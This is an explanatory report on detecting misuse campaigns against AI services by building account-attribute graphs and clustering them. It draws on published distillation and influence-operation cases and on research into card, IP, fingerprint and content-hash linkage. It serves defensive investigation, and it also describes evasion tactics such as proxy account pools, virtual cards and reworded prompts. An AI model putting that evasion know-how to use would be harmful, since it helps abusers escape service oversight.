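# Community detection on account-attribute graphs to assemble misuse campaigns

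## Why misuse campaigns are assembled from many accounts

Community detection on account-attribute graphs is a method for working out which accounts on an online service belong together. Investigators at the service record what the accounts share, such as a payment card, an internet address or a device. They draw these connections as a network and run an algorithm that divides it into groups. They hope to recover a misuse campaign, which is a set of related violations of the service's rules by one person or organisation, or by several working together, usually across several accounts. People who abuse a service at scale often spread the work across so many accounts that each one, viewed alone, could pass for an ordinary customer's.

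AI companies published several large cases in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its Claude models. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can use the technique to copy abilities it did not pay to develop. According to Anthropic, the three laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

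Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large stocks of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When the provider bans one account, a new one takes over its traffic, so the network has no single point of failure. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba alone. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

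Spreading the work also keeps the volume per account low. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day if the load was even. Plenty of office workers send a chatbot more than that, so a simple limit on volume would not have caught these accounts. Such a limit might well catch an account like those Alibaba used, which at the campaign's peak sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each.

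### A harmless prompt, sent many times

The requests can be unremarkable in both content and number. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen repeatedly, which casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A student or consultant could have written it, so a reviewer who saw it in one account would have no reason to act.

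Anthropic says that variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Suppose 300 accounts each send 100 variations, for 30,000 in total (the numbers are invented). Each account, viewed alone, looks like a person with a favourite template. But 300 unrelated customers would want different things and word their requests differently, so it would be odd for them all to insist on written-out reasoning about the same kind of task. Someone training a model would want that, because the written-out reasoning is the training data.

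Nearly identical prompts can also appear in hundreds of unrelated accounts for innocent reasons, such as when a prompt comes from a popular tutorial or is built into a widely used app. Repeated text is therefore a reason to examine the accounts together, but other evidence is needed to establish that the same people control them.

Sometimes the violation does not appear in the content at all. Anthropic described a China-based app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 individuals. The model's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any exchange. To see the fraud, an investigator had to know about the apps, the payments,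 and the throwaway customer organisations that the studio had registered.

### What the companies disclose about linking accounts

An investigator needs to find out which accounts belong together and, separately, who is behind them. Most of the signals that Anthropic named in February help identify who is behind the accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular laboratories by correlating IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and examining request metadata (the technical information sent with a request) and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, other companies that had observed the same actors corroborated the attribution. For Moonshot, the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

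The DeepSeek case is the most informative about which accounts belong together. Anthropic observed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which it interpreted as load balancing, or dividing traffic among many channels so that none is overloaded. It reported shared payment methods only for DeepSeek. Moonshot used several different types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. These kinds of signal vary a good deal in strength, and a shared card is usually better evidence than a shared IP address.

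Anthropic has not published its clustering method. It wrote in February that it had built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and in September that it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts associated with proxy networks. It did not say in either statement whether the tools use a graph, how they weigh the signals, or how often they group unrelated accounts. The secrecy is understandable because people running misuse campaigns could use a published method to avoid detection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the groupings.

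Later results do not show how well Anthropic links accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data, and The Straits Times, in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, reported that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns. However, much of the reduction came from safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

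OpenAI uses the word "cluster" when it announces bans. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. The users of the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills in the United States. Social media accounts posing as Americans then posted the results. The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against American trade and technology policy. OpenAI lists traits shared by the accounts in each cluster, such as the language of the prompts and the use of VPNs (services that hide a user's location), but doesn't explain how it grouped the accounts.

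OpenAI gave more detail about accounts on the social network X, where the evidence is public. It had found a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked, and it judged that they probably belonged to the same network as the X accounts of "Tech and Tariffs". Several kinds of evidence supported this judgment. Accounts from both sets had quoted the same post within a few hours of each other, and one set had reposted material from the other. The accounts that quoted the post were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. One account had also shared a few images already known from an operation OpenAI exposed in 2025, but OpenAI called this overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

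People who run misuse campaigns also think about how their accounts could be linked. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users gave ChatGPT a work report that discussed how to keep Facebook from detecting coordination. It recommended using backup accounts and separating activity between accounts.

### Account, operator and campaign

This report distinguishes between accounts, operators and campaigns. An account is a login registered with the service, usually with an email address, a history of use and perhaps a means of payment. An operator is the person or organisation that actually controls one or more accounts. A campaign is a set of related violations, whoever commits them.

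In "Data Center Bandwagon", the accounts are those OpenAI banned. The operator was likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients, and the campaign was the covert effort to influence opinion. The clients are separate from the operator. They presumably paid for the work, but OpenAI gives no indication that they controlled the logins.

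In published cases, a campaign does not always have one operator, and an operator does not always have a clearly defined set of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "No Bell", an operation in which the company banned a single account that produced articles about African politics. The same report describes "Trolling Stone", a campaign with several operators. Users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, one of them connected to a for-hire actor, generated comments about the arrest of an alleged cult leader in Argentina. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) distinguishes at least two operators who promoted the same sham research institute, each of whom also worked on Telegram channels.

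Many people can also use a single account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller used to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the terms used here, the reseller was the operator, and one of its customers wrote the application. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct grouping of a proxy network's accounts may contain the work of several unrelated customers.

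An investigator may find the accounts without learning who ultimately ran them. When OpenAI banned further clusters from Russia and Iran in October 2026, it did not disclose the number of accounts or the ultimate operators, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

### The accounts as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Four accounts, A to D, might share a payment card, an IP address or a device. The service recognises a device by its fingerprint, a combination of technical settings that tends to differ between machines. Each specific card, address or device is an attribute value. For example, "payment card" is a kind of attribute, and card 1 is a value.

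| Account | Card 1 | Device 1 | IP address 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | used | used | |
| B | used | used | |
| C | | used | used |
| D | | | used |

The table can be drawn as a graph with seven nodes, one for each account and one for each attribute value, and seven edges, one for each "used" in the table. Every edge connects an account to an attribute value. A graph whose nodes fall into two classes, with edges only between the classes, is called bipartite, and this kind of bipartite graph is an account-attribute graph.

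The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there, so the degree of an attribute value is the number of accounts that used it. Device 1 has degree 3 because three accounts used it, while card 1 and IP address 1 each have degree 2. A card with degree 3 is unusual, but the IP address of a large university network might have a degree in the thousands.

A and D have no attributes in common in the table, but a path connects them through device 1, C and IP address 1. A connected component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along edges, with no edge leaving the set. All seven nodes here form one component. An investigator who assumed that each component belonged to one operator would group D with the other accounts because of a single IP address, which C and D may have shared because their users stayed at the same hotel.

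If we add two more accounts, E and F, and a second card that D, E and F all used, perhaps because their owners are a family, the graph is still one component. The first card and a device link A, B and C, the second card links D, E and F, and only one IP address connects the two groups. Each group is a community, a set of nodes more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the graph. An algorithm that looks for communities can separate the two groups, while one that looks for components would return them as one.

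Neither algorithm has any information about the hotel. If C and D had shared the address because the same operator ran both accounts from one office, the graph would look the same, and dividing it into two communities would be a mistake.

### The order of the work

The method has five steps.

1. Collect attributes. The investigators decide which shared things to record for each account, and over what period.
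2. Build the graph. Every account and every attribute value becomes a node, and every recorded use becomes an edge.
3. Weight the links. Two accounts that share a card nobody else has used have a stronger connection than two that share the address of a university, so a link should count for less as the shared value becomes more common.
4. Cluster the graph. An algorithm groups the accounts, either by connected components or by a community method.
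5. Review the clusters. People examine each group, look for innocent explanations, and decide whether it is a campaign, part of one, or an accident of shared infrastructure. In the outline of its work that it gives in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company places investigation and attribution between the detection of suspicious activity and the ban, and it undertakes to name who is responsible only where the evidence allows.

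## The attributes that link accounts and what each one proves

Collecting attributes is worthwhile only if operators reuse them. They generally do, because cards, devices and addresses cost money. At an invented price of $100 per phone, running 300 accounts on separate phones would cost $30,000, while running thirty accounts on each phone would cost $1,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection*, found that most accounts belonging to one attacker or group at the Chinese payment service Alipay used only a small number of devices. Ban and Duan (2018), in *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs*, likewise argue that fraudsters use few phone numbers and IP addresses to keep costs down. Operators who spend more reuse attributes less, which lowers coverage, the proportion of their accounts that an investigator can link.

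Accounts run by different people can also share attribute values. One connected component that Liu and colleagues drew from the Alipay data contains 7 malicious accounts and 20 normal ones. A shared value is evidence of a common operator only to the extent that one operator's accounts share it more often than strangers' accounts do. That difference can vary a great deal, even from one card to another.

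### Hard links and soft links

*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) distinguishes hard links from soft links. A hard link is a shared identity credential, such as a phone number, email address, payment card, bank account or national identity number. A soft link is a shared circumstance, such as a device fingerprint, browser cookie or IP address. Liu treats a hard link as enough to merge accounts, and soft links as hints to add up. The shared payment methods that Anthropic reported in the DeepSeek case would be hard links. Content hashes, which Liu doesn't list, belong with the soft links because anyone can copy a text.

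Liu clustered 25 million accounts at a payment platform. Clustering on hard links alone missed the fraud rings that avoided reusing credentials. Adding soft links roughly doubled the share of known fraudulent accounts that the clusters captured, and some of the new rings shared IP addresses and devices but no credentials.

Liu describes the precision as high but gives no figure, so we can't tell from the experiment how often two accounts with a hard link have the same operator. The largest group connected by hard links had 847 accounts. One very busy operator could run all of them, or some could be linked by a credential that many people legitimately use. A kind of attribute is called "hard" because it is usually strong evidence of a shared operator, but individual values can be much weaker evidence.

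### Payment cards

Most services don't store card numbers. A payment processor keeps the number and gives the service a token, a string that stands for the card. Many processors also supply a card fingerprint, which is the same for a given card number no matter which customer enters it. This fingerprint is the value to record. It usually works only within one processor, so a service that uses two may count one card as two.

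The last four digits of a card number, which appear on every receipt, don't prove that two accounts share a card. There are only 10,000 possible endings, so a service with a million cards on file would have about 100 cards for each. Adding the expiry date gives perhaps 600,000 combinations (60 months times 10,000 endings), which is still fewer than the number of cards.

Accounts that share a card innocently usually belong to a family or a company. A parent may pay for three children's accounts, and an office manager may put the whole department's subscriptions on one company card. A dozen company accounts with the same card, the same address and similar work can look very much like a small misuse campaign. Stolen cards cause worse confusion, because if a thief pays for ten accounts with a card whose owner is also a customer, the card links the victim's account to the thief's.

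Virtual cards can hide the fact that several accounts share a payer. Some banks let a customer create new card numbers that all charge the same bank account, so an operator can give each login its own number. The bank could connect these numbers, but the service sees unrelated cards. The service may notice from the first digits that the numbers come from the same issuer, but so do those of every other customer of that bank. Phone wallets can also hide a match, because they often substitute a different number for the one on the plastic card.

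A card number typically lasts for several years, so a match between a payment in January and another in October is still evidence that the two accounts are linked. Prepaid gift cards are an exception because people give them away and resell them. Public figures on how many people share a typical card are scarce, so a service that wants to know has to sample its own shared cards and find out who uses each one.

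### IP addresses

An IP address is easy to record because every request carries one, but it is much harder to tell who is using it. Most homes have a router that gives each device a private address and uses network address translation (NAT) to send all traffic out under a single public one. Offices and universities do the same on a larger scale, so hundreds of colleagues or thousands of students can appear under a few addresses.

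Internet providers often add another layer. IPv4, the older kind of address, has 32 bits, which allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries ran out of unallocated ones in the early 2010s. Providers responded with carrier-grade NAT, which puts many subscribers behind one public address. Subscribers don't choose this and generally don't know about it. Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, write in *One IP address, many users* (2025) that a single IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. They found carrier-grade NAT especially common in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, where providers have few addresses for their many users.

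Li and Freeman (2020), in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, found even larger groups of users sharing an address at Facebook, with hundreds of thousands on some addresses. Some users also went through thousands of addresses in a week. This makes old rules of thumb risky. In 2018, Ban and Duan called it highly suspicious for more than 1,000 users to log in from the same IP address, but that could be normal on a mobile network with carrier-grade NAT.

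A service can try to recognise the crowded addresses. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier on more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses that belonged to single subscribers. Diversity of traffic was the best clue, because thousands of independent people use many kinds of browser and visit many unrelated sites, whereas a single machine can send just as many requests with little variety. The classifier was correct about 98% of the time on addresses outside its training data. Some of the labels came from records that network operators maintain by hand, and the classifier tended to misclassify VPN addresses as carrier-grade NAT when ordinary broadband customers had neighbouring addresses.

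A VPN sends the traffic of many customers out through a small set of addresses. Many people choose a VPN for privacy or use one because their employer requires it, and the operator of a misuse campaign may choose the same VPN to hide. Two accounts behind one VPN address may therefore share nothing except the VPN service.

Internet providers also reassign addresses. Strowes's *Address Assignment Practices in IPv4 and IPv6* draws on data from measuring devices in homes that reported their public address every 15 minutes. At Deutsche Telekom, devices with only an IPv4 connection spent just under 60% of their time on assignments that lasted a day or less. If account A used such an address on Monday and account B used it on Thursday, they were quite possibly in different households. The service therefore needs to record the time of each use and count two accounts as sharing an address only if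 they used it within a short period, perhaps the same day.

The newer IPv6 addresses have 128 bits and mostly avoid the crowding seen with IPv4. Li and Freeman found that each IPv6 address had fewer users, but that each user kept an address for a much shorter time. A provider normally gives a subscriber a block of addresses, so the service has to decide how much of the address to keep. A common choice is the first 64 bits, written /64, which ignores address changes within one home. Li and Freeman concluded that either the /64 or the full address works best for security.

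No single prefix length suits every provider, though. Strowes found that many gave each subscriber a /56, which contains 256 /64 blocks, while Comcast typically gave only one /64 and Netcologne a /48, which contains 65,536. If the service groups addresses by /64, an operator with a /56 can switch between blocks and look like 256 households. Grouping by /56 prevents this but may combine as many as 256 Comcast customers.

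### Device and browser fingerprints

A website can query a browser for its version, language, time zone, screen size, number of processor cores, graphics hardware and much else. The service usually joins these values and hashes them, which means converting them into a short code that is always the same for the same values. This code is called the browser's fingerprint.

Many studies have measured how often a fingerprint belongs to only one browser. The early ones, Panopticlick in 2010 and AmIUnique a few years later, relied on volunteers, many of whom were interested in privacy and probably had unusual browsers. Two later analyses studied visitors to a French news site. The second, *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020), covers nearly 2 million browsers. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) used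 paid participants in the United States, which makes its sample smaller but closer to the general public.

| Data | Sample | Attributes | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick | 470,161 fingerprints | 8 | 83.6% |
| AmIUnique | 118,934 fingerprints | 17 | 89.4% |
| French news site, first analysis | about 2 million fingerprints | 17 | 33.6% |
| French news site, second analysis | about 4.1 million fingerprints | 262 | 81.8% |
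| US participants | 8,400 people | 13 | 60.2% |

The two French rows come from the same experiment and differ mainly in how many attributes the researchers used, so a claim that fingerprints are unique means little unless you know which attributes they include. Uniqueness also depends on the type of device. In the second French analysis, about 84% of desktop browsers were unique at a given time but only 42% of mobile ones, presumably because phones of the same model are made alike.

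Uniqueness also falls as the sample grows. In the American data, the roughly 3,340 people without a unique fingerprint shared about 920 fingerprints, or three to four people per fingerprint. Berke and colleagues note that the average number of people who share a value rises roughly in proportion to the sample size, so a service with millions of customers should expect far larger groups.

Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) collected data from millions of Chrome browsers for *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* and found that many attributes, such as language and keyboard layout, are strongly correlated. Suppose one customer in 20 has the browser set to French and one in 20 has a French keyboard. If the two settings were independent, one customer in 400 would have both. But the two groups are mostly the same people, so the true figure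 is closer to one in 20, and a match on both settings is hardly stronger evidence than a match on one.

How long a fingerprint lasts depends on whether one compares the hash of the whole set of attributes or the attributes individually. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 1,905 browsers in which half changed their fingerprint in less than five days and 80% in less than ten. Yet in the second French analysis, an average of more than 91% of a browser's attributes were unchanged after nearly six months. Both can be true because a single browser update is enough to change the hash.

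Comparing attributes separately and accepting a near match works very well for checking a login, but it would falsely link many accounts in an investigation. In the French study, requiring at least 232 of 262 attributes to be identical gave an error rate of 0.61%, both for failing to recognize the same browser and for mistaking two different browsers for the same one. A login check compares a browser with one stored record, whereas an investigator compares every account with every other. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, and at the same error rate, roughly 305,000 of them would match falsely.

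Even a match on both browser fingerprint and IP address can connect two different people. In some cases in the French data, two browser cookies alternated behind the same fingerprint and IP address. The researchers took this as a sign of several identical computers on one private network, such as an office that buys its laptops in bulk. Family computers and library terminals have the same effect because several people use one machine.

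Browser makers are deliberately making it harder to link accounts by browser fingerprint. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* (2025) reports that new defences in Firefox 145, at first limited to private browsing and a strict mode, cut the share of users who look unique by almost half. TechRadar's *Firefox's new anti-fingerprinting protections cut user tracking by 70%* puts that share at 20% with the protections and more than 60% with none. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that Firefox 151 then made several values, including the available screen resolution and the number of touch points, uniform for all users by default. Uniform values make different users look alike, while defences that add random noise can make one browser look like several.

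A phone app can sometimes read a more durable identifier, such as the IMEI, a serial number built into the phone. Wu and Chen (2021), in *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud*, studied a company that paid customers for inviting friends. Their data had 24,623 links between accounts and 19,833 phones, an average of about 1.2 accounts per phone. A rule that flagged any phone with at least three accounts caught 4,763 accounts, while all their methods together flagged 33,346. The rule could only work where the company had recorded the phone, and it evidently had no phone on record for most of the 93,237 accounts in the data. An IMEI can also link unrelated accounts over time, because people sell their old phones.

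### Content hashes

The last family of attributes describes what the accounts send. The simplest value is an exact hash of a prompt or file. Before hashing, the service normalises the text, for example by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces, so that trivial differences don't change the hash. But a good cryptographic hash still changes completely when one word changes, so an operator who inserts a different company name into each prompt will never produce the same hash twice.

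MinHash finds texts that are nearly the same. It starts by breaking each text into short overlapping phrases. Take "act as an expert data analyst" (text A) and "act as an expert tax analyst" (text B), and use phrases of two words. Each text has five phrases, three of them in common, and there are seven different phrases overall. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared phrases divided by the number of different ones:

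J = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

Comparing full lists of phrases for millions of texts would be slow, so MinHash estimates J from a few numbers per text. It uses several hash functions, each putting the phrases in a different random order. For each order, it keeps only the position of whichever of the text's phrases comes first in that order.

| Phrase | Text | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
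| act as | both | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| as an | both | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| an expert | both | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| expert data | A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| data analyst | A | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| expert tax | B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| tax analyst | B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest in A | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest in B | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The two texts' lowest positions agree in two of the four orders, so the estimated similarity is 0.5. This works because each of the seven phrases is equally likely to come first, and the texts agree exactly when that phrase is one of the three they share. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/7, which is also the true similarity. Four orders give only a crude estimate, but with 200 the typical error (the square root of J(1 − J)/200) would be about 0.035.

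SimHash does a similar job. It turns each phrase into a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros, and sets each position of the final hash to the value most of the phrases have there. If 40 phrases have a one in some position and 20 have a zero, rewording three or four phrases won't change the final hash in that position. Two long texts with small differences therefore get hashes that differ in only a few positions. The hash also takes up much less space than 200 MinHash values.

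Perceptual hashes apply the idea to images. One simple version shrinks a picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, and records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right. This gives 64 ones and zeros that mostly stay the same after compression, a filter or a slight crop. In *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*, Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025) used perceptual hashes, together with text and contact details, to connect advertisements that might involve trafficking victims. They found that generic wording and pictures, and pictures stolen from other people's advertisements, linked unrelated posters.

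To use near-duplicates in a graph, the service gives each group of similar texts or images one label, which becomes the attribute value. It has to set a similarity threshold, and a group can still include texts with little in common, because text A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. Texts don't expire as addresses do, but a language model can reword each prompt so thoroughly that the versions share few phrases, and then MinHash and SimHash will find few matches.

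A prompt template from a public tutorial shows how little an exact match can prove. Suppose 50,000 people read the tutorial and 2% of them paste its template into the service, which makes 1,000 unrelated accounts. An operator pastes it into 40 more (all these numbers are invented). There are now 1,040 accounts with the same hash. If an investigator picks two of them at random, the chance that both belong to the operator is

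(40 × 39) / (1,040 × 1,039) ≈ 0.0014

or about one in 700. The match is perfect and the conclusion is almost certainly wrong. If the template had never been public and only the operator's 40 accounts used it, every pair would be a correct link, although the hash would look no different. An investigator should therefore search for the text online before relying on it, and look for changes that the tutorial doesn't contain. If the operator added a misspelt instruction of their own, that sentence is worth hashing separately.

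## Building the account-attribute graph

The numbers from here on come from an invented example with a new set of accounts, A to H. The service has 10,000 accounts in total. One operator controls A, B, C and D, another controls E, F and G, and H belongs to an innocent customer, but the investigators don't know this yet. They have recorded two payment cards (c1 and c2), a device fingerprint (f1), two content hashes (h1 and h2) and the address of a mobile gateway (g1), through which a phone company sends many subscribers' traffic.

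| Account | c1 | f1 | h1 | c2 | h2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |

The gateway's users are D, E, H and 997 other innocent customers. The remaining 8,995 accounts share no attribute values with any other account. The example leaves out values that only one account used, because they don't link accounts.

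The table shows part of the incidence matrix, **B** (in bold to distinguish it from account B). It has a row for each account and a column for each attribute value, with a 1 where the account used the value and a 0 where it didn't. Each 1 is an edge of the account-attribute graph, so the sum of a column is the degree of that value. Nearly all the entries are 0, and a service normally stores only the 1s. There are 15 of them for the cards, fingerprint and hashes, and 1,000 for the gateway.

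### Linking accounts directly

Many clustering algorithms expect a graph with only one kind of node. The projection is such a graph. It keeps the accounts, drops the attribute values, and joins two accounts if they share at least one value. To count the shared values for every pair at once, we multiply **B** by its transpose, which is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. In the notation of Arthur (2019), in *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, the entry for accounts i and j is

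Aᵢⱼ = Σₘ BᵢₘBⱼₘ

The product BᵢₘBⱼₘ is 1 only if both accounts used value m. Accounts B and C both used c1, f1 and h1, so their entry is 3.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
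| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal only counts how many values each account used, and the projection ignores it.

A value that d accounts used adds d edges to the bipartite graph. In the projection, it joins every pair of those accounts, which adds d(d − 1)/2 edges. Card c1 adds three edges to either graph, but the gateway's 1,000 edges become 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500. The other five values together join only nine pairs of accounts, so more than 99.99% of the projected edges come from the gateway address, which is almost no evidence that two accounts are related.

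Projection can also greatly increase the number of links in real data. *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs* (Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio, 2006) projected a file-sharing network with 55.8 million links and got 10.1 billion, which raised the memory needed from less than half a gigabyte to more than 80 gigabytes. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets from the 2019 British election campaign. Linking accounts that had mentioned the same users produced 1.15 billion edges among 61,177 accounts, or about 61% of all possible pairs.

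The projection also loses the reason for each link. In the second table, D and E have a 1 because of the gateway, and A and D have a 1 because of a content hash, but the two entries look the same. Giving common values less weight partly fixes this. However, *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) uses three small networks to show that very different bipartite graphs can have the same projection. In a simpler example, three accounts all use one card. In another graph, one pair of accounts shares a card, a second pair shares a device and the third pair shares an address. Both graphs project to a triangle with a 1 on each side, although the second involves three separate coincidences.

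### A recipe from research on social media

Most published work on account-attribute graphs concerns social media, where researchers can see posts but not payment cards. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues describe a general four-phase method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020).

1. Choose a trace, meaning some recorded behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to have in common, such as posting the same images.
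2. Build a bipartite graph of accounts and traces, leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Project it onto the accounts and, if chance could explain many of the links, keep only the strongest.
4. Extract the clusters. The researchers used connected components in all five of their case studies.

In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues linked Twitter accounts that had used the same handle, an @name that one account can give up and another can take. The data came from requests to a bot-detection service and contained 54 million records with 1.9 million handles. The resulting network had 7,879 accounts. In one cluster, 23 accounts had taken the same handle within five days. The largest component contained 722 accounts that shared 181 handles, and a community detection algorithm divided it into 13 groups. The researchers suspected that the groups were different campaigns by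 the same people, but left the question open.

The recipe looks for accounts that act together, which may have different owners. In another case study, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts that had tweeted identical sequences of hashtags. They had all used an app that tweeted at President Trump for its users when someone died from gun violence.

The filtering in the third phase was fairly crude. In two of the case studies, the researchers kept the 0.5% of links with the highest similarity. They suggested that later work test each link against chance, and two of them helped develop such a test in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026), by Silva, Pote and colleagues. The new method builds separate bipartite graphs for reposts, hashtags and web links, then gives each pair of accounts a similarity between 0 and 1, giving more weight to rare items.

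To find out how much similarity to expect by chance, imagine the data as a list with an account and an item on each line. Shuffling the item column leaves each account as active as before and each item as popular, but any remaining matches are accidental. Silva and colleagues approximate this by drawing 100,000 random similarities for accounts with the same activity levels as the real pair. If β of them are at least as high as the real similarity, the p-value is

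p = (1 + β)/(1 + 100,000)

The similarity expected by chance between two accounts depends heavily on how active they are. In hashtag data from a Cuban influence operation, the median was about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each, and over 0.9 for two with 500 each. A fixed similarity threshold would have treated two real pairs alike because both had a similarity of about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active one.

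The method ranks accounts by suspicion by multiplying the p-values across the three kinds of trace, and then across each account's partners. In nine datasets with 152,000 accounts, the best version ranked a random account from an influence operation above a random ordinary one about 75% of the time, on average. The figure was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. These scores cover only accounts with enough activity to test, which were 124 of 699 in one Chinese operation. This activity requirement would be an even bigger problem for a service that links accounts by payment card, since most customers use only one or two cards.

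Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, start with products whose ratings have an unusual distribution rather than with an account graph. They then look for accounts that repeatedly reviewed such products. This could find accounts that share few attributes, but it only works if the campaign distorts something like a rating, and plenty of misuse, such as distillation, doesn't.

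### How long a shared value counts

The builder must also choose an observation window, the period whose records go into the graph. The 404 accounts that used the gun-control app on one day were part of a cluster of 1,175 accounts found over a longer period. A short window can therefore cut off part of a group, but lengthening it gives strangers more time to use the same address or device.

IP addresses need a separate, much narrower time window, and even one day is too long for a busy gateway. If each of the gateway's 1,000 users logs in once at a random moment in one day, a one-day window links all 499,500 pairs, while a one-minute window links only about 690. But the one-minute window also fails to link the accounts of an operator who logs in to one account per hour, even if nobody else uses the address.

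Wu and Chen used a 30-second window at an online shop with about 1.2 million accounts. The resulting graph had 95,827 accounts and 92,413 edges. They report that precision, the share of flagged accounts that were high-risk, dropped significantly with longer windows. The drop is plausible, but the exact figures are doubtful because they give the number of known high-risk accounts as 7,600 and then count 69,532 of them among the flagged accounts.

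Their system reduces the number of edges by linking each account only to the next one that used the address. If 1,000 accounts use it in quick succession, this takes 999 edges instead of the 499,500 needed to link every pair. The connected components stay the same, but a dense group becomes a chain, so a community detection algorithm can no longer use density to identify the group.

In a bipartite graph, the builder can get a similar effect by combining the address and the period into one attribute value, such as "g1 between 14:00 and 14:10". Uses of g1 at 14:09 and 14:11 then count as different values. Overlapping periods would catch such pairs but require more nodes and edges.

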